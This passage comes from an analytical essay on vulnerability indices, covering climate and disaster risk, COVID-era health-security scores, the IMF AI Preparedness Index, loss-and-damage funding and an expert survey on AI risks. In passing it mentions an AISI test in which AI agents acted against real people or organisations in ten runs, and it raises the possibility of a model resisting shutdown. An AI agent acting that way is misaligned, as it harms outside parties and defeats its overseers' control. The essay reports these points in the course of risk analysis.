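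He first asks what could justify a formula for combining indicators. No theory of vulnerability is precise enough to fix how many doctors offset a given amount of poverty. As the Potsdam institute summarises his argument, theory can hardly support the step from indicators to an index, and nobody can validate the results empirically. Expert opinion is a common substitute, but experts usually disagree about which dimensions matter most, so the remaining option is data on past harm.

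A researcher who studies one floodplain can estimate an index's weights from the damage in past floods instead of inventing them. Some houses will have flooded badly in the last three floods and others not, and a few features, such as wall material and floor height, may explain most of the difference. Nobody can estimate weights this way for Mozambique's vulnerability to climate change, which covers dozens of hazards and future conditions for which there are no records.

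Hinkel's conclusion may be too strict about raising awareness, since a rough ranking can draw attention to a problem even if its formula is arbitrary. But his distinction seems right, and it applies easily to AI. Hospitals have suffered many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up computer files and demand payment, so someone could plausibly build an index of which hospitals in one country an attack would close longest. An index of a nation's vulnerability to advanced AI would have almost no data for estimating its weights.

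### When two indices agree

Supporters of global indices can point out that different teams, using different indicators, get similar results. Feldmeyer and colleagues tested this by comparing the 2019 results of INFORM, which the European Commission's research centre developed with international partners, and a version of the WorldRiskIndex. They combined INFORM's scores for vulnerability and lack of coping capacity because the WorldRiskIndex defines vulnerability more broadly. Then they averaged the countries' scores within 35 of the regions climate scientists use, and ranked the regions.

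For most regions, the WorldRiskIndex and INFORM rankings differed by no more than three places, and for none by more than six. Both ranked much of Africa, followed by South Asia, among the most vulnerable. Agreement was weaker in the middle of the rankings, and the scores could differ a good deal. Central Europe, for example, averaged 34 points on the WorldRiskIndex and 18 on INFORM. Feldmeyer and colleagues concluded that we can have high confidence in where the major hotspots are.

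INFORM and the WorldRiskIndex are not independent, though. They share eight vulnerability indicators: income inequality, adult literacy, sanitation, clean water, doctors per person, health spending, corruption and undernourishment. By the researchers' count, that is eight of about 31 in INFORM and of about 22 in the WorldRiskIndex.

By a rough calculation, the overlap in indicators is too small on its own to explain how closely the two rankings match. If every indicator had equal weight and was unrelated to all the others, the eight shared indicators would produce a correlation between the two indices of 8 / √(31 × 22), or about 0.31. Counting two near-matches, on poverty and gender inequality, as shared would raise the correlation to 0.38.

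The rest of the agreement probably arises because the other indicators are correlated too. Countries with few hospital beds also tend to have few roads, bad schools and weak governments, so an assessor can replace half of the indicators and still find the same countries at the bottom. Feldmeyer and colleagues similarly explain that many simultaneous problems dominate the results in highly vulnerable regions. This makes the finding robust, but it also suggests that both indices largely measure how poor and badly governed a country is, and national income alone would have identified most of the hotspots.

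Regional averages also make agreement between indices easier. If one index ranks a country too high and its neighbour too low, the errors partly cancel. The study therefore gives stronger support for ranking West Africa above Northern Europe in vulnerability than for ranking one West African country above another. Garschagen and colleagues, whom Bekaert and colleagues cite, compared national rankings and found fairly strong agreement on vulnerability and capacity, but major inconsistencies on exposure and overall risk.

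Even perfect agreement between the two methods would show only that their results are consistent, because both could share the same error. To find out whether the scores are right, someone has to check them against harm that occurred.

### A country scorecard for AI risk

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) extended the method to advanced AI in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. Like Touzet and colleagues, they thought that tests of a model's capabilities leave out too much, and they wanted to assess the society that will have to live with the model. Their framework sorts indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and they applied it to two dangers. The table gives some of their suggestions.

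| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; share of businesses attacked | Hospital beds; infant mortality; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of security professionals; how widely people install software repairs | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medicines; trained responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards; public knowledge of AI | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA; long-term health planning; protection of infrastructure |

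They also list national income, tax revenue, the quality of the civil service, democracy and peace as signs of vulnerability to both.

The categories overlap, as Gandhi and colleagues concede for vulnerability and coping capacity. A hospital's ordinary beds count under vulnerability and its emergency services under coping capacity, but the same nurses would staff both in an epidemic. The researchers considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did not respond at all, which they thought was more precise but too hard to measure.

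They tested the framework on Australia, whose AI policy they knew well. Some of their findings are specific and useful. In 2024, only 15% of government bodies met the country's required cybersecurity practices. Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which matters because an attacker might order part of a dangerous virus. The military's health command had not run a course on chemical and biological threats since 2012.

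Other figures are hard to interpret. About 30% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees reported a cyber incident, compared with an average of about 20% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australian businesses may be easier to attack, or better at noticing attacks. The number of developers on the code-sharing site GitHub stands in for the number of security professionals, and Australia ranks 19th with 1.8 million. Most of these developers presumably do not work in security, and a total count favours countries with large populations. The table grades Australia's health plans B− against a NATO standard and attributes the grade to "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's model.

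Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score, which seems wise given the Australian data. Australia ranked in the top tier of a UN agency's cybersecurity index in the same year that 85% of its government bodies failed to meet the required practices. Averaging these two results would make Australia look middling, but a minister needs to know that the national strategy is admirable and that most departments are not carrying it out.

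Their biggest difficulty was that they had no baseline for judging whether Australia was well enough prepared. They had neither defined an adequate level of resilience nor collected comparable data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only how Australia compares with other countries. Its health system came fifth in the world on one measure, but it could rank that high even if no country were ready for an AI-assisted biological attack.

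Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such assessments to decide how cautious a model should be, for example by making it refuse more requests for help with hacking in countries with weak defences. This would help only if attackers and victims were usually in the same country. A criminal in a well-defended country can attack a hospital in a badly defended one, so a developer that relaxed its safeguards in the first country might endanger patients in the second. National scores seem more useful to the government that must fix the weaknesses.

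The framework leaves out loss of control. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but found that the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity were still underdeveloped. They cite early work on measuring human oversight, on how AI companies use their own models internally, and on emergency responses. A country-level score may also be unsuitable for this risk, because Australia could score perfectly in all three areas and still be harmed by a system that a company in another country had failed to control.

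### Prepared for AI, or just rich?

The IMF's index has the overall score that Gandhi and colleagues avoided and covers far more countries, but it measures something different, which the IMF describes as preparedness to adopt AI. A country that adopts AI quickly may also be more exposed to harm from AI.

The two schemes also score internet use in opposite directions. The IMF treats a high share of people online as a sign of preparedness. Gandhi and colleagues treat Australia's 97% as a sign of vulnerability, because people who depend on digital services lose more in a cyberattack. INFORM, which is designed for crises such as earthquakes and wars, counts internet users as part of coping capacity. All three choices are reasonable, because an internet connection helps people earn a living and hear warnings but also gives attackers a way in. But anyone who used the IMF's index to measure safety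 from AI would be counting this indicator in the wrong direction for cyber risk.

It is also questionable whether the IMF's index measures much that is specific to AI. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compares the index with its own estimate of how much AI contributes to the automation of each country's work. The correlation across 117 countries is 0.90, and it falls to 0.42 after controlling for GDP. The index therefore contains some information beyond national wealth, but it accounts for only about 17% of the remaining variation in the estimate. For the innovation and integration dimension alone, controlling for GDP lowers the correlation from 0.75 to 0.07.

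The IMF checked its weights by combining the indicators with a statistical method related to Cutter's, and found that the results were equivalent to those of simple averages. This is reassuring about the weights, but we would also expect it if most of the indicators rose and fell together with income, because then the weights would hardly matter.

Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, tested whether parts of the IMF's index add anything to a measure of human capital, which covers people's health, education and employment. He dropped the IMF's own human capital dimension to avoid counting the same advantage twice. For each of 144 countries he calculated

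N × H × (1 + A × C)

where N is population, H is human capital, A combines digital infrastructure with innovation, and C is regulation and ethics. Population and human capital alone explained 84.9% of the differences in countries' total economic output in 2024, and the full formula explained 88.2%. The gain is real but small, and it need not have anything to do with AI. Good networks and competent governments raised output long before ChatGPT. Shin himself says that the measure does not estimate AI's effect on productivity.

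World Bank economist Pierre Mandon took a more optimistic view in *AI readiness is a policy choice*. He compared each country's IMF score with what the sophistication of its exports and research would predict, and found 24 countries that did significantly better, including only one low-income country, Rwanda. Regulation and ethics was the main driver in every income group, and Mandon advises poorer governments to start there, for instance by setting up an AI office and adopting a privacy law, as Rwanda and Ghana have done.

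The scores are weak evidence for that advice, though it may be good. The IMF's indicators include neither an AI office nor a privacy law. The regulation dimension uses surveys of perceptions about how well the law adapts to digital business, how effective the government is and how far citizens can hold it to account. A country with an unusually competent government for its level of development would score well on this dimension even if it had done nothing about AI. Mandon's finding probably reflects good administration in general.

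The Netherlands is another of the 24. The childcare benefits scandal was over by 2023, the year the IMF's index covers, but the country would probably have scored almost as well in 2018, when the accusations were still going out. The index doesn't measure whether someone flagged by an algorithm can get an explanation or an appeal.

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index is also getting old. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reports that the data its team downloaded from the IMF in October 2026 still gave scores for 2023: 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China. These scores are easy to misread as a ranking of AI powers. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, partly because so many of its indicators are based on perceptions, but IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, published on an Indian government website, gives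 India's rank of 72nd in its second sentence.

Gandhi and colleagues' framework has the better chance of measuring something other than wealth and administration. Its general indicators, such as income and tax revenue, measure those two things, so an overall score would probably be close to the IMF's. But it also covers specific precautions, such as screening DNA orders and installing software repairs promptly, which a rich country can neglect and a poorer one can take. Data on these precautions are the hardest to collect. Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index that published useful detail on its components, and they often struggled to get up-to-date figures even for Australia, which they had chosen partly because they expected its data to be public.

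## Validation: whether vulnerability scores predict harm

An assessor can build an index carefully and still be wrong about who will be harmed. In *Developing Credible Vulnerability Indicators for Climate Adaptation Policy Assessment*, Eriksen and Kelly (2007) examined five studies that measured vulnerability country by country, and concluded that researchers had neglected to verify their results. Three of the studies ranked countries. Only five countries appeared in the top 20 of more than one ranking, and only Cambodia appeared in all three. Some disagreement was inevitable, because one ranking covered fewer than 40 countries. But a fund for the 20 most vulnerable countries would have chosen mostly different countries depending on which ranking it used.

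Researchers can check a vulnerability score by building it slightly differently to see whether the results change, by comparing it with other scores, or by comparing it with deaths, damage or other harm that occurred. People often call all three validation, but Rufat, Tate and colleagues point out in *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?* (2019) that an index can be stable, or agree with another index, and still represent vulnerability badly.

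### Building the same index differently

Tate (2011) rebuilt the most common kinds of social vulnerability index using other reasonable choices at each step. Which choice affected the rankings most depended on the index's design. In indexes that simply add up indicators, it was the rescaling method. In those that first group indicators into themes, it was the weights. In those that use factor analysis, as Cutter and her colleagues' index of US counties does, it was the choice of indicators and the size of the areas. The designs with themes were the most robust.

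In *Uncertainty Analysis for a Social Vulnerability Index*, Tate (2013) compared an index with its alternatives one neighbourhood at a time. The index was statistically biased in about a third of neighbourhoods, and its rankings became less precise as vulnerability increased, so it was least reliable for the places a relief agency would most want to find. Most US indices also ignore the sampling error in the census survey they use, according to research by Saba and Ash described in Risk and Resilience Hub's *Preparedness* (2026).

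In *Evaluating social vulnerability indicators*, Spielman, Tuccillo and colleagues (2020) tested the most widely used of these measures, Cutter and her colleagues' index, usually called SoVI. They calculated 21 versions: one for all US counties, one for each of ten federal emergency regions, and one for a single state or small group of states in each region. The same county could get strikingly different results in different versions, even though its data did not change. Two counties in the same state should have kept their order whether or not the calculation included the rest of the country.

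They also found that a rise in unemployment often lowered a county's vulnerability score. Factor analysis can cause this. Suppose the counties with the most unemployment in one region are big cities, which also have the highest incomes. The method may combine unemployment and income into one factor. If the assessor decides that this factor represents wealth and subtracts it from the score, unemployment gets subtracted too.

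Smith, Holler and Heo (2023), in *Reproduction of Spielman et al.’s 2020 Evaluation of the Social Vulnerability Index*, repeated the calculations and got the same national scores, to two decimal places, for all 3,143 counties. But they adapted the original code, so they would also have reproduced some of its mistakes. Both sets of regional scores leave out the same 34 counties in Hawaii and Alaska because the code did not assign those states to a region.

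### Comparing scores with losses

In *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016) compared five US indices, three of resilience and two of vulnerability, with disaster outcomes in counties across the south-east of the country. Four of the five explained property damage in the way theory predicted, three explained deaths, and only two explained which counties received disaster declarations. According to Rufat and colleagues' summary, both vulnerability indices were significantly related to property loss, but neither was significantly related to deaths.

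Disaster declarations are a questionable measure of harm because they depend on politicians as well as the weather. When Cutter and her colleagues introduced SoVI, they compared it with declarations and found a weak relationship, with slightly fewer declarations in more vulnerable counties. The index may have been wrong, or poorer counties may have been worse at getting help.

Rufat and colleagues found only eleven studies from 2008 to 2017 that tested a social vulnerability index against real outcomes. Only about half accounted for how severe the hazard was in each place. Without that adjustment, an index may seem to predict losses just because poor people live on the lowest ground, in which case it is measuring exposure rather than vulnerability.

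They then ran their own test on Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in October 2012. They compared neighbourhoods on four outcomes, adjusting for water depth and for the tendency of adjacent neighbourhoods to resemble each other. Besides SoVI, they tested an index with weights from experts, an index from the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), and a method that sorts neighbourhoods into five types instead of scoring them. The table shows whether more vulnerable neighbourhoods had worse outcomes.

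| Method | Share of residents applying for aid | Share of renters with damaged belongings | Share of homes damaged | Property loss relative to house prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoVI | As expected | No clear link | As expected | No clear link |
| Expert weights | As expected | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| CDC index | No clear link | Opposite | Opposite | Opposite |
| Five types | As expected | As expected | As expected | As expected |

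The three indices correlated with each other, at between 0.35 and 0.75, but this agreement was not good evidence that they predicted harm. Before the adjustments, their only significant correlation with any of the outcomes was a negative one, between the CDC index and affected renters.

The scores fail to predict harm partly because the same indicator can mean different things a few miles apart. The CDC index treats a household without a car as more vulnerable, which makes sense in a suburb where people need to drive away from a flood. But in Manhattan, many well-off people take the subway and don't own a car.

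Even the successes were modest. SoVI and water depth together explained only about 2% of the variation in aid applications before the researchers accounted for similarities between neighbouring areas. The method that sorted neighbourhoods into five types did best largely because of one type, those with many older people and nursing home residents. The type with the highest general vulnerability was clearly linked only to property loss. The researchers also ran more than 100 statistical tests, so some of the weaker links could be due to chance.

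The outcome measures are imperfect too. Officials recorded damage only if a household had applied for aid. If the most vulnerable people did not know about the aid or were afraid to apply, a good index would look worse than it was. Damage in the first weeks may also be the wrong thing to predict, because water rises as high in a rich family's basement as in a poor one's. The families may differ more in whether they are home two years later. After Hurricane Katrina, fewer people returned to the New Orleans neighbourhoods that scored as more vulnerable, though the correlation was only −0.3.

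Rufat and colleagues advise caution in using these indices for high-stakes decisions. Their advice seems right, especially for the CDC index, which its makers promote to emergency planners.

### Fifteen times as many deaths

The IPCC's 2022 report gives much more encouraging evidence that vulnerability scores predict harm. It found with high confidence that deaths from floods, droughts and storms between 2010 and 2020 were 15 times higher in highly vulnerable regions than in regions with very low vulnerability. Its assessment of vulnerability drew on INFORM and the WorldRiskIndex, the two global indices that largely agree about where the hotspots are.

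Both results can be true because countries differ far more than neighbourhoods do. Rich and poor districts of New York get the same storm warnings and can call the same ambulance service, while a very poor country may have neither. Suppose luck, such as whether a storm arrives at high tide, can triple a place's death toll or cut it to a third. A fifteenfold difference due to vulnerability would usually still be visible, but luck would often hide a 30% difference due to vulnerability between neighbourhoods.

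The IPCC also compared averages for large groups at opposite ends of the scale, and averaging cancels out much of the luck. Such a comparison doesn't show that the indices can correctly rank two similar countries. The IPCC measured harm by deaths, whereas most of the US tests used property or other losses. In the Red Cross figures for the 1990s, deaths per disaster were far higher in poor countries, but financial losses were greater in rich ones.

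A fifteenfold difference is strong evidence that something about these countries matters, but that something may be mostly poverty. Eriksen and Kelly describe a study by Yohe and Tol that tested several national characteristics, including education, life expectancy and political rights, against the harm from natural disasters. Only income per person and income inequality were significantly related to that harm. To justify its dozens of indicators, an index should predict deaths better than income does, and the IPCC's comparison does not test this. INFORM also counts people affected by recent disasters among its vulnerable groups, so its score partly records the kind of harm it is supposed to predict.

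A global fund can reasonably use a vulnerability index to decide that Chad needs more help than Denmark, but there is much less evidence to support a mayor using one to choose between two streets.

### The best-prepared country of 2019

The closest precedent for scoring countries on their preparedness for AI comes from public health. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100. COVID-19 appeared within months, which gave researchers a rare chance to test a score published before the disaster.

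In early studies, the index predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly. Haider and colleagues reported in 2020 that countries' scores did not correlate with their COVID-19 deaths or with how quickly they detected the disease. Abbey and colleagues found that year that the index did not predict how well the mostly rich members of the OECD had responded. By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded about 2,500 deaths per million people, while Australia, which ranked fourth in the index, had recorded fewer than 100.

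These comparisons were biased against the index in two ways. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. They also tend to count deaths more completely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the disease kills 5% of people over 70 and 0.1% of everyone else, and that everyone catches it. A country where 15% of people are over 70 loses 0.84% of its population. A country where 3% are over 70 loses 0.25%, even if its hospitals are no better. If the younger country also records only a third of its deaths, the older one appears to have a death rate ten times higher.

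Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems in 2023 by adjusting for age and using excess deaths. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal times, so they include deaths that nobody attributed to COVID-19. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. This makes the index look considerably better, though researchers who choose their adjustments after seeing the outcome can find some that help. The evidence is still mixed. In *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators adjusted for age and other factors and found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or death rates among the infected. They did find lower infection rates where people trusted their government and each other.

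The Global Health Security Index measured what countries had, such as laboratories and emergency plans, more than what their governments would do with them. France had doctors and weather forecasts in the summer of 2003, but thousands of people still died in the heat wave. Scores for AI preparedness are likely to have the same weakness, because laws and strategies are easy to count. Gandhi and colleagues relied on the index when they tried out their AI framework on Australia. Australia's high score looked justified in the first two years of the pandemic, but the high score for the United States was badly misleading.

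### What AI scores could be checked against

Good records already exist for some AI harms. Researchers have used payroll data to test occupational exposure scores, with mixed results. US hospitals must report breaches of health data that affect 500 or more people, so an index of hospitals' weaknesses could at least be compared with those breaches, though data theft is a different harm from disrupted care, such as cancelled operations. An index of how little recourse people have against automated decisions could be compared with the number of decisions that courts later overturn. That record would miss people who never appealed, who may have the least recourse.

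The obvious general source of data on harm is a collection of AI incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, where editors review reports that anyone can submit, mostly from the news. The OECD runs a monitor that searches news coverage automatically. These collections were designed to help people learn from past failures, and they do that well, but they are much less suitable for measuring how much harm each country has suffered.

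An incident usually gets into the AI Incident Database only if a journalist hears about it, and most of the reports there are in English. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Hausa is therefore less likely to appear than one that does so in English. Harms that victims can't see are also less likely to appear. Someone whose job application was rejected by a program, for example, may never learn that a program was involved. The Dutch parents received demands for money for years before the affair became national news, so a record based on the press would have shown little harm while much of it was happening.

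It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database treats the Dutch affair, which affected tens of thousands of families, as one incident, and a chatbot that insults a single customer can also be one. The AISI test in July, in which agents acted against real people or organisations in ten runs, could count as one incident or ten. We know about it because AISI noticed and published a report. An organisation with worse monitoring might have missed it.

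Heatwave records from sub-Saharan Africa are an extreme example of this problem. Harrington and Otto pointed out in 2020 that EM-DAT, the main international disaster database, listed only two heatwaves there since 1900, with 71 deaths in total. For Europe it listed 83 heatwaves in about 40 years, with more than 140,000 deaths. Sub-Saharan Africa has certainly had more than two heatwaves, but few governments there monitored them or counted the deaths. A researcher who validated an index of vulnerability to heat against this database would wrongly conclude that poverty and a lack of hospitals reduce heat deaths.

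The IPCC's fifteenfold figure covers floods, droughts and storms, but not heat. Floods are easier to see than heat, so flood records are probably better, but Eriksen and Kelly warn that developing countries may underreport disaster deaths in general. If they do, the true difference is larger than fifteenfold.

A test of AI preparedness scores against incident counts could easily go wrong in the same way as the heat example. Countries that score well tend to use more AI and have more journalists and regulators looking for problems, so they would report more incidents. A critic could conclude that preparation is useless, when the scores had only predicted which countries keep better records of incidents.

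### What a fair test would need

Rufat and colleagues suggest that researchers should be able to complete the sentence "If you are more vulnerable, then …" before they choose an outcome to measure. For a hospital facing AI-assisted attacks, the ending might be "an attack will stop surgery for longer". Researchers would publish their scores before the attacks, count lost days of surgery using data from every hospital rather than news reports, and adjust for the number and skill of the attacks. They would also check whether the scores predicted the losses better than a simple measure such as the hospital's budget.

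Researchers would need to follow many hospitals to test whether the scores predict closures. Suppose attacks close 5% of hospitals for at least a day each year, and researchers follow 200 hospitals for two years. About 20 would close. If hospitals in the half with worse scores close twice as often as the rest, the split would be roughly 13 to 7. That would be weak evidence, because 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 hospitals, the expected split would be about 133 to 67, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

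Adjusting for the hazard is harder when attackers choose their targets. Criminals prefer weak targets, so a poorly defended hospital may suffer more attacks because it is vulnerable. Adjusting for the number of attacks would then also remove part of what the score should predict. It would be better to report results both with and without that adjustment.

Publishing the scores can also make a sound prediction look wrong, because a hospital that receives a bad score may fix its backups and then come through an attack easily. Researchers can partly avoid this by calculating scores from old data and comparing them with attacks that have already happened, as long as they don't adjust the scores to fit. But those attacks used older AI, and even a two-year study would be slow for a field in which some measures of models' cyber abilities double every few months. Eriksen and Kelly describe a similar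 limitation in climate research, where past disasters can show how well people coped with the weather of the time, but not how well they would adapt to a different climate.

No past record can test a score for an unprecedented catastrophe. A global loss of control has never happened, so nobody can compare the countries that survived it well with those that survived it badly. If it did happen, there might be nobody left to make the comparison. Its absence so far is not evidence that any country is well prepared, and it is only weak evidence about the size of the hazard. Ten years without a catastrophe are statistically compatible with a yearly chance as high as 26%, because even at that rate ten years would pass without one about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

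Drills can test parts of a vulnerability score. A regulator can order a data centre to shut down a model without warning and time how long it takes, or ask a hospital to work on paper for a day. Failing one of these drills would be strong evidence of a weakness, but a success is harder to interpret because the data centre's staff would be shutting down a model that was not resisting shutdown.

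## Responsibility: who is vulnerable and who should act

Even a vulnerability score that predicted harm perfectly would not show who should pay to prevent it. In climate politics, governments have argued over that question for more than thirty years, and a country's vulnerability is a recognised reason for it to ask for money.

### A promise to countries that nobody defined

Developed countries promised in Article 4.4 of the 1992 UN climate convention to help developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change with the costs of adapting. The convention does not say which countries those are. *The Political Dimension of Vulnerability* (Klein and Möhner, 2011) describes how negotiators kept changing the answer. The convention's preamble lists small islands and countries with low-lying coasts, dry land or areas liable to floods, a description that also fits the Netherlands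 and Australia. In 2007 negotiators gave special mention to the least developed countries (a UN list of very poor states), small island states, and African countries affected by drought, desertification and floods. In 2009 they extended this to all of Africa, and in 2010 they stopped naming groups. According to IDDRI, a French policy institute, the groups mentioned in 2007 include most of the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, 91 out of 134.

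Some governments suggested ranking countries with a vulnerability index. Klein (2009), in *Identifying Countries that are Particularly Vulnerable to the Adverse Effects*, argued that scientists could not settle which countries are most vulnerable this way, because a ranking requires a judgement about how bad deaths are compared with broken roads and lost species. Suppose climate change will kill 1,000 people and do $1 billion of damage in country X, and kill 200 people and do $10 billion of damage in country Y. X is more vulnerable if a life is valued at more than $11.25 million ($9 billion / 800), and Y is if it is valued at less. Scientists can estimate the deaths and the damage, but they have no special authority over the value of a life. Klein concluded that any agreed ranking would have to be negotiated.

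The choice of values matters most in the middle of a ranking. Countries there resemble each other, and a fund has to set a cutoff somewhere among them, so the choice can decide which ones get money.

Klein and Möhner compared three funds that had to choose anyway.

| Fund | How it chose countries | What complicated the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Global Climate Change Alliance (EU) | Accepted only least developed countries and small island states | It also favoured countries keen to discuss climate policy with the EU |
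| Pilot Program for Climate Resilience (World Bank) | Experts picked out high-risk regions, then screened the countries in them | The experts warned that many African countries they had left out might be more vulnerable |
| Adaptation Fund (UN) | Countries declared themselves particularly vulnerable | The money went to whoever applied first with a proposal that met the guidelines |

When Klein and Möhner wrote, the Adaptation Fund had not rejected any proposal for failing to show particular vulnerability. They thought that letting countries declare themselves vulnerable was the most feasible model for the much larger Green Climate Fund, which governments were then designing. This avoids a quarrel over who is vulnerable, but funding proposals on a first-come, first-served basis probably favours governments with enough staff to write a good proposal quickly, and the most vulnerable countries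 are unlikely to have such governments.

People who agree on who is vulnerable may still disagree on who should get help. Füssel imagined two equally poor countries that face the same cyclones, one of them badly governed. The people in the badly governed country are in more danger, which is a reason to send it more money, but its government is partly to blame and may use the money badly, which is a reason to send less. The decision also depends on which principle of fairness is used. Giving every country the same sum favours small countries, while spending where each dollar prevents the most harm favours places where adapting is cheap.

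### Money for loss and damage

The same problem returned with "loss and damage", the negotiators' term for harm that occurs despite emission cuts and adaptation. Governments agreed to create a fund for it in 2022 and adopted the fund's basic rules in 2023. According to Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks climate finance, developed countries wanted the fund to concentrate on a few priorities and a limited number of especially vulnerable countries, while developing countries wanted it to serve all of them. The negotiators settled the disagreement by repeating the 1992 phrase "particularly vulnerable". According to Climate Funds Update's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*, the fund is open to every "particularly vulnerable" developing country that belongs to both the convention and the Paris Agreement.

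The fund's board still had to divide its first $250 million, which can pay for at most 50 projects because grants range from $5 million to $20 million. In April 2025 the board reserved at least half of the money for small island states and least developed countries. In Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year and what comes next*, board member Thompson recalls threatening to lock colleagues in the room until they agreed. Many members from developing countries insisted, however, that this decision should not bind the fund later.

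Developing countries wanted contributions to follow the polluter-pays principle. Developed countries refused, and under the founding decision the arrangements "do not involve liability or compensation". Contributions are voluntary, and by February 2026 governments had pledged about $817 million and paid in about $445 million. Some researchers put developing countries' losses at around $400 billion a year, so the pledges would cover about 0.2% of one year's losses.

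At the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, New Zealand said it was too early to give the fund new guidance because the fund had not yet approved its first requests. Hong (2026) reports this in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries. After floods in Nepal and China that August, the fund's board had to hold an extraordinary meeting before it could provisionally set aside $21.6 million for requests outside the normal application period. Developing countries asked for a standing procedure for fast payments, but the final text mentions the idea only indirectly.

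### What 272 experts said about AI

No treaty promises anything to people who are particularly vulnerable to AI. But researchers have begun to ask who is vulnerable and who is responsible. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put both questions to 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

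The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they gave a score from 1 to 5 to seven kinds of actor: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers (which supply computing power or data), governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and "affected stakeholders".

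Users and affected stakeholders had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically got 3 or 4, and infrastructure providers mostly got 2. General-purpose developers and governance actors got responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks, while affected stakeholders mostly got 2 or 3. One expert wrote that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible could make the harm worse.

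The experts agreed most about the extremes. Saeri and colleagues counted ratings as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and most answers matched it. Ratings with a median vulnerability of 5 passed this test 81% of the time, compared with 14% for those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could resolve most disagreements about vulnerability, whereas disagreements about responsibility are largely about values. Klein would presumably reply that vulnerability is partly about values too.

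In this study, vulnerability means sensitivity plus exposure, and exposure includes depending on AI as well as dealing with it. The definition leaves out adaptive capacity, so two secretaries with equally exposed jobs would get the same score even if only one had savings. The experts may not have kept to this definition. A company that rents computing power to AI developers depends heavily on AI, so it should score high on exposure. Its rating of 2 suggests the experts thought it would suffer little, or perhaps that it could easily recover, which the definition does not cover.

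### The catastrophe estimates

The study's experts estimated that if governments and companies carried on as before, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more.

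A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others, since $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but in one tournament an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe.

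Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of the experts' beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The experts know about AI risks but have no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert rated only the risks they were familiar with, so some estimates come from few people. Only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

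Readers also cannot combine the figures. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because they did not ask for a joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. For example, a reckless race between AI companies could make several risks worse at once.

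### Who are the affected stakeholders?

The study defines affected stakeholders as "entities indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs". That covers nearly everyone, including the Dutch parents, their neighbours who never claimed a benefit, and the owner of a café near a closed hospital.

A single vulnerability rating for the public is hard to interpret because the group is so mixed. The 26,000 or so parents in the early Dutch estimate were roughly 0.15% of the population. An expert who pictured the average resident might have rated the public's vulnerability to that system as 1, while one who pictured the parents would have chosen 5, and the two could still have agreed on every fact. The median shows which picture was more common among the experts, but it can't help a government identify the affected parents.

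The user category is more of a problem because it includes some of the people who cause the harm. A criminal who asks a chatbot for malware is a user, and so is the hospital clerk whose computer the malware locks. Both get the same vulnerability and responsibility scores, even though the clerk needs protection and the criminal needs to be stopped. One expert objected that users often provoke toxic output on purpose. Another wanted a separate category for people on the receiving end of a service that uses AI, since a person refused a loan by a bank's biased system is more vulnerable than the bank.

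Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some categories combine unlike actors, but more categories would have added ratings to an already long survey. Their results support the general claim that the people most at risk from AI have little control over it, but don't show which members of the public a regulator should help first.

### Could a vulnerability map let the source off?

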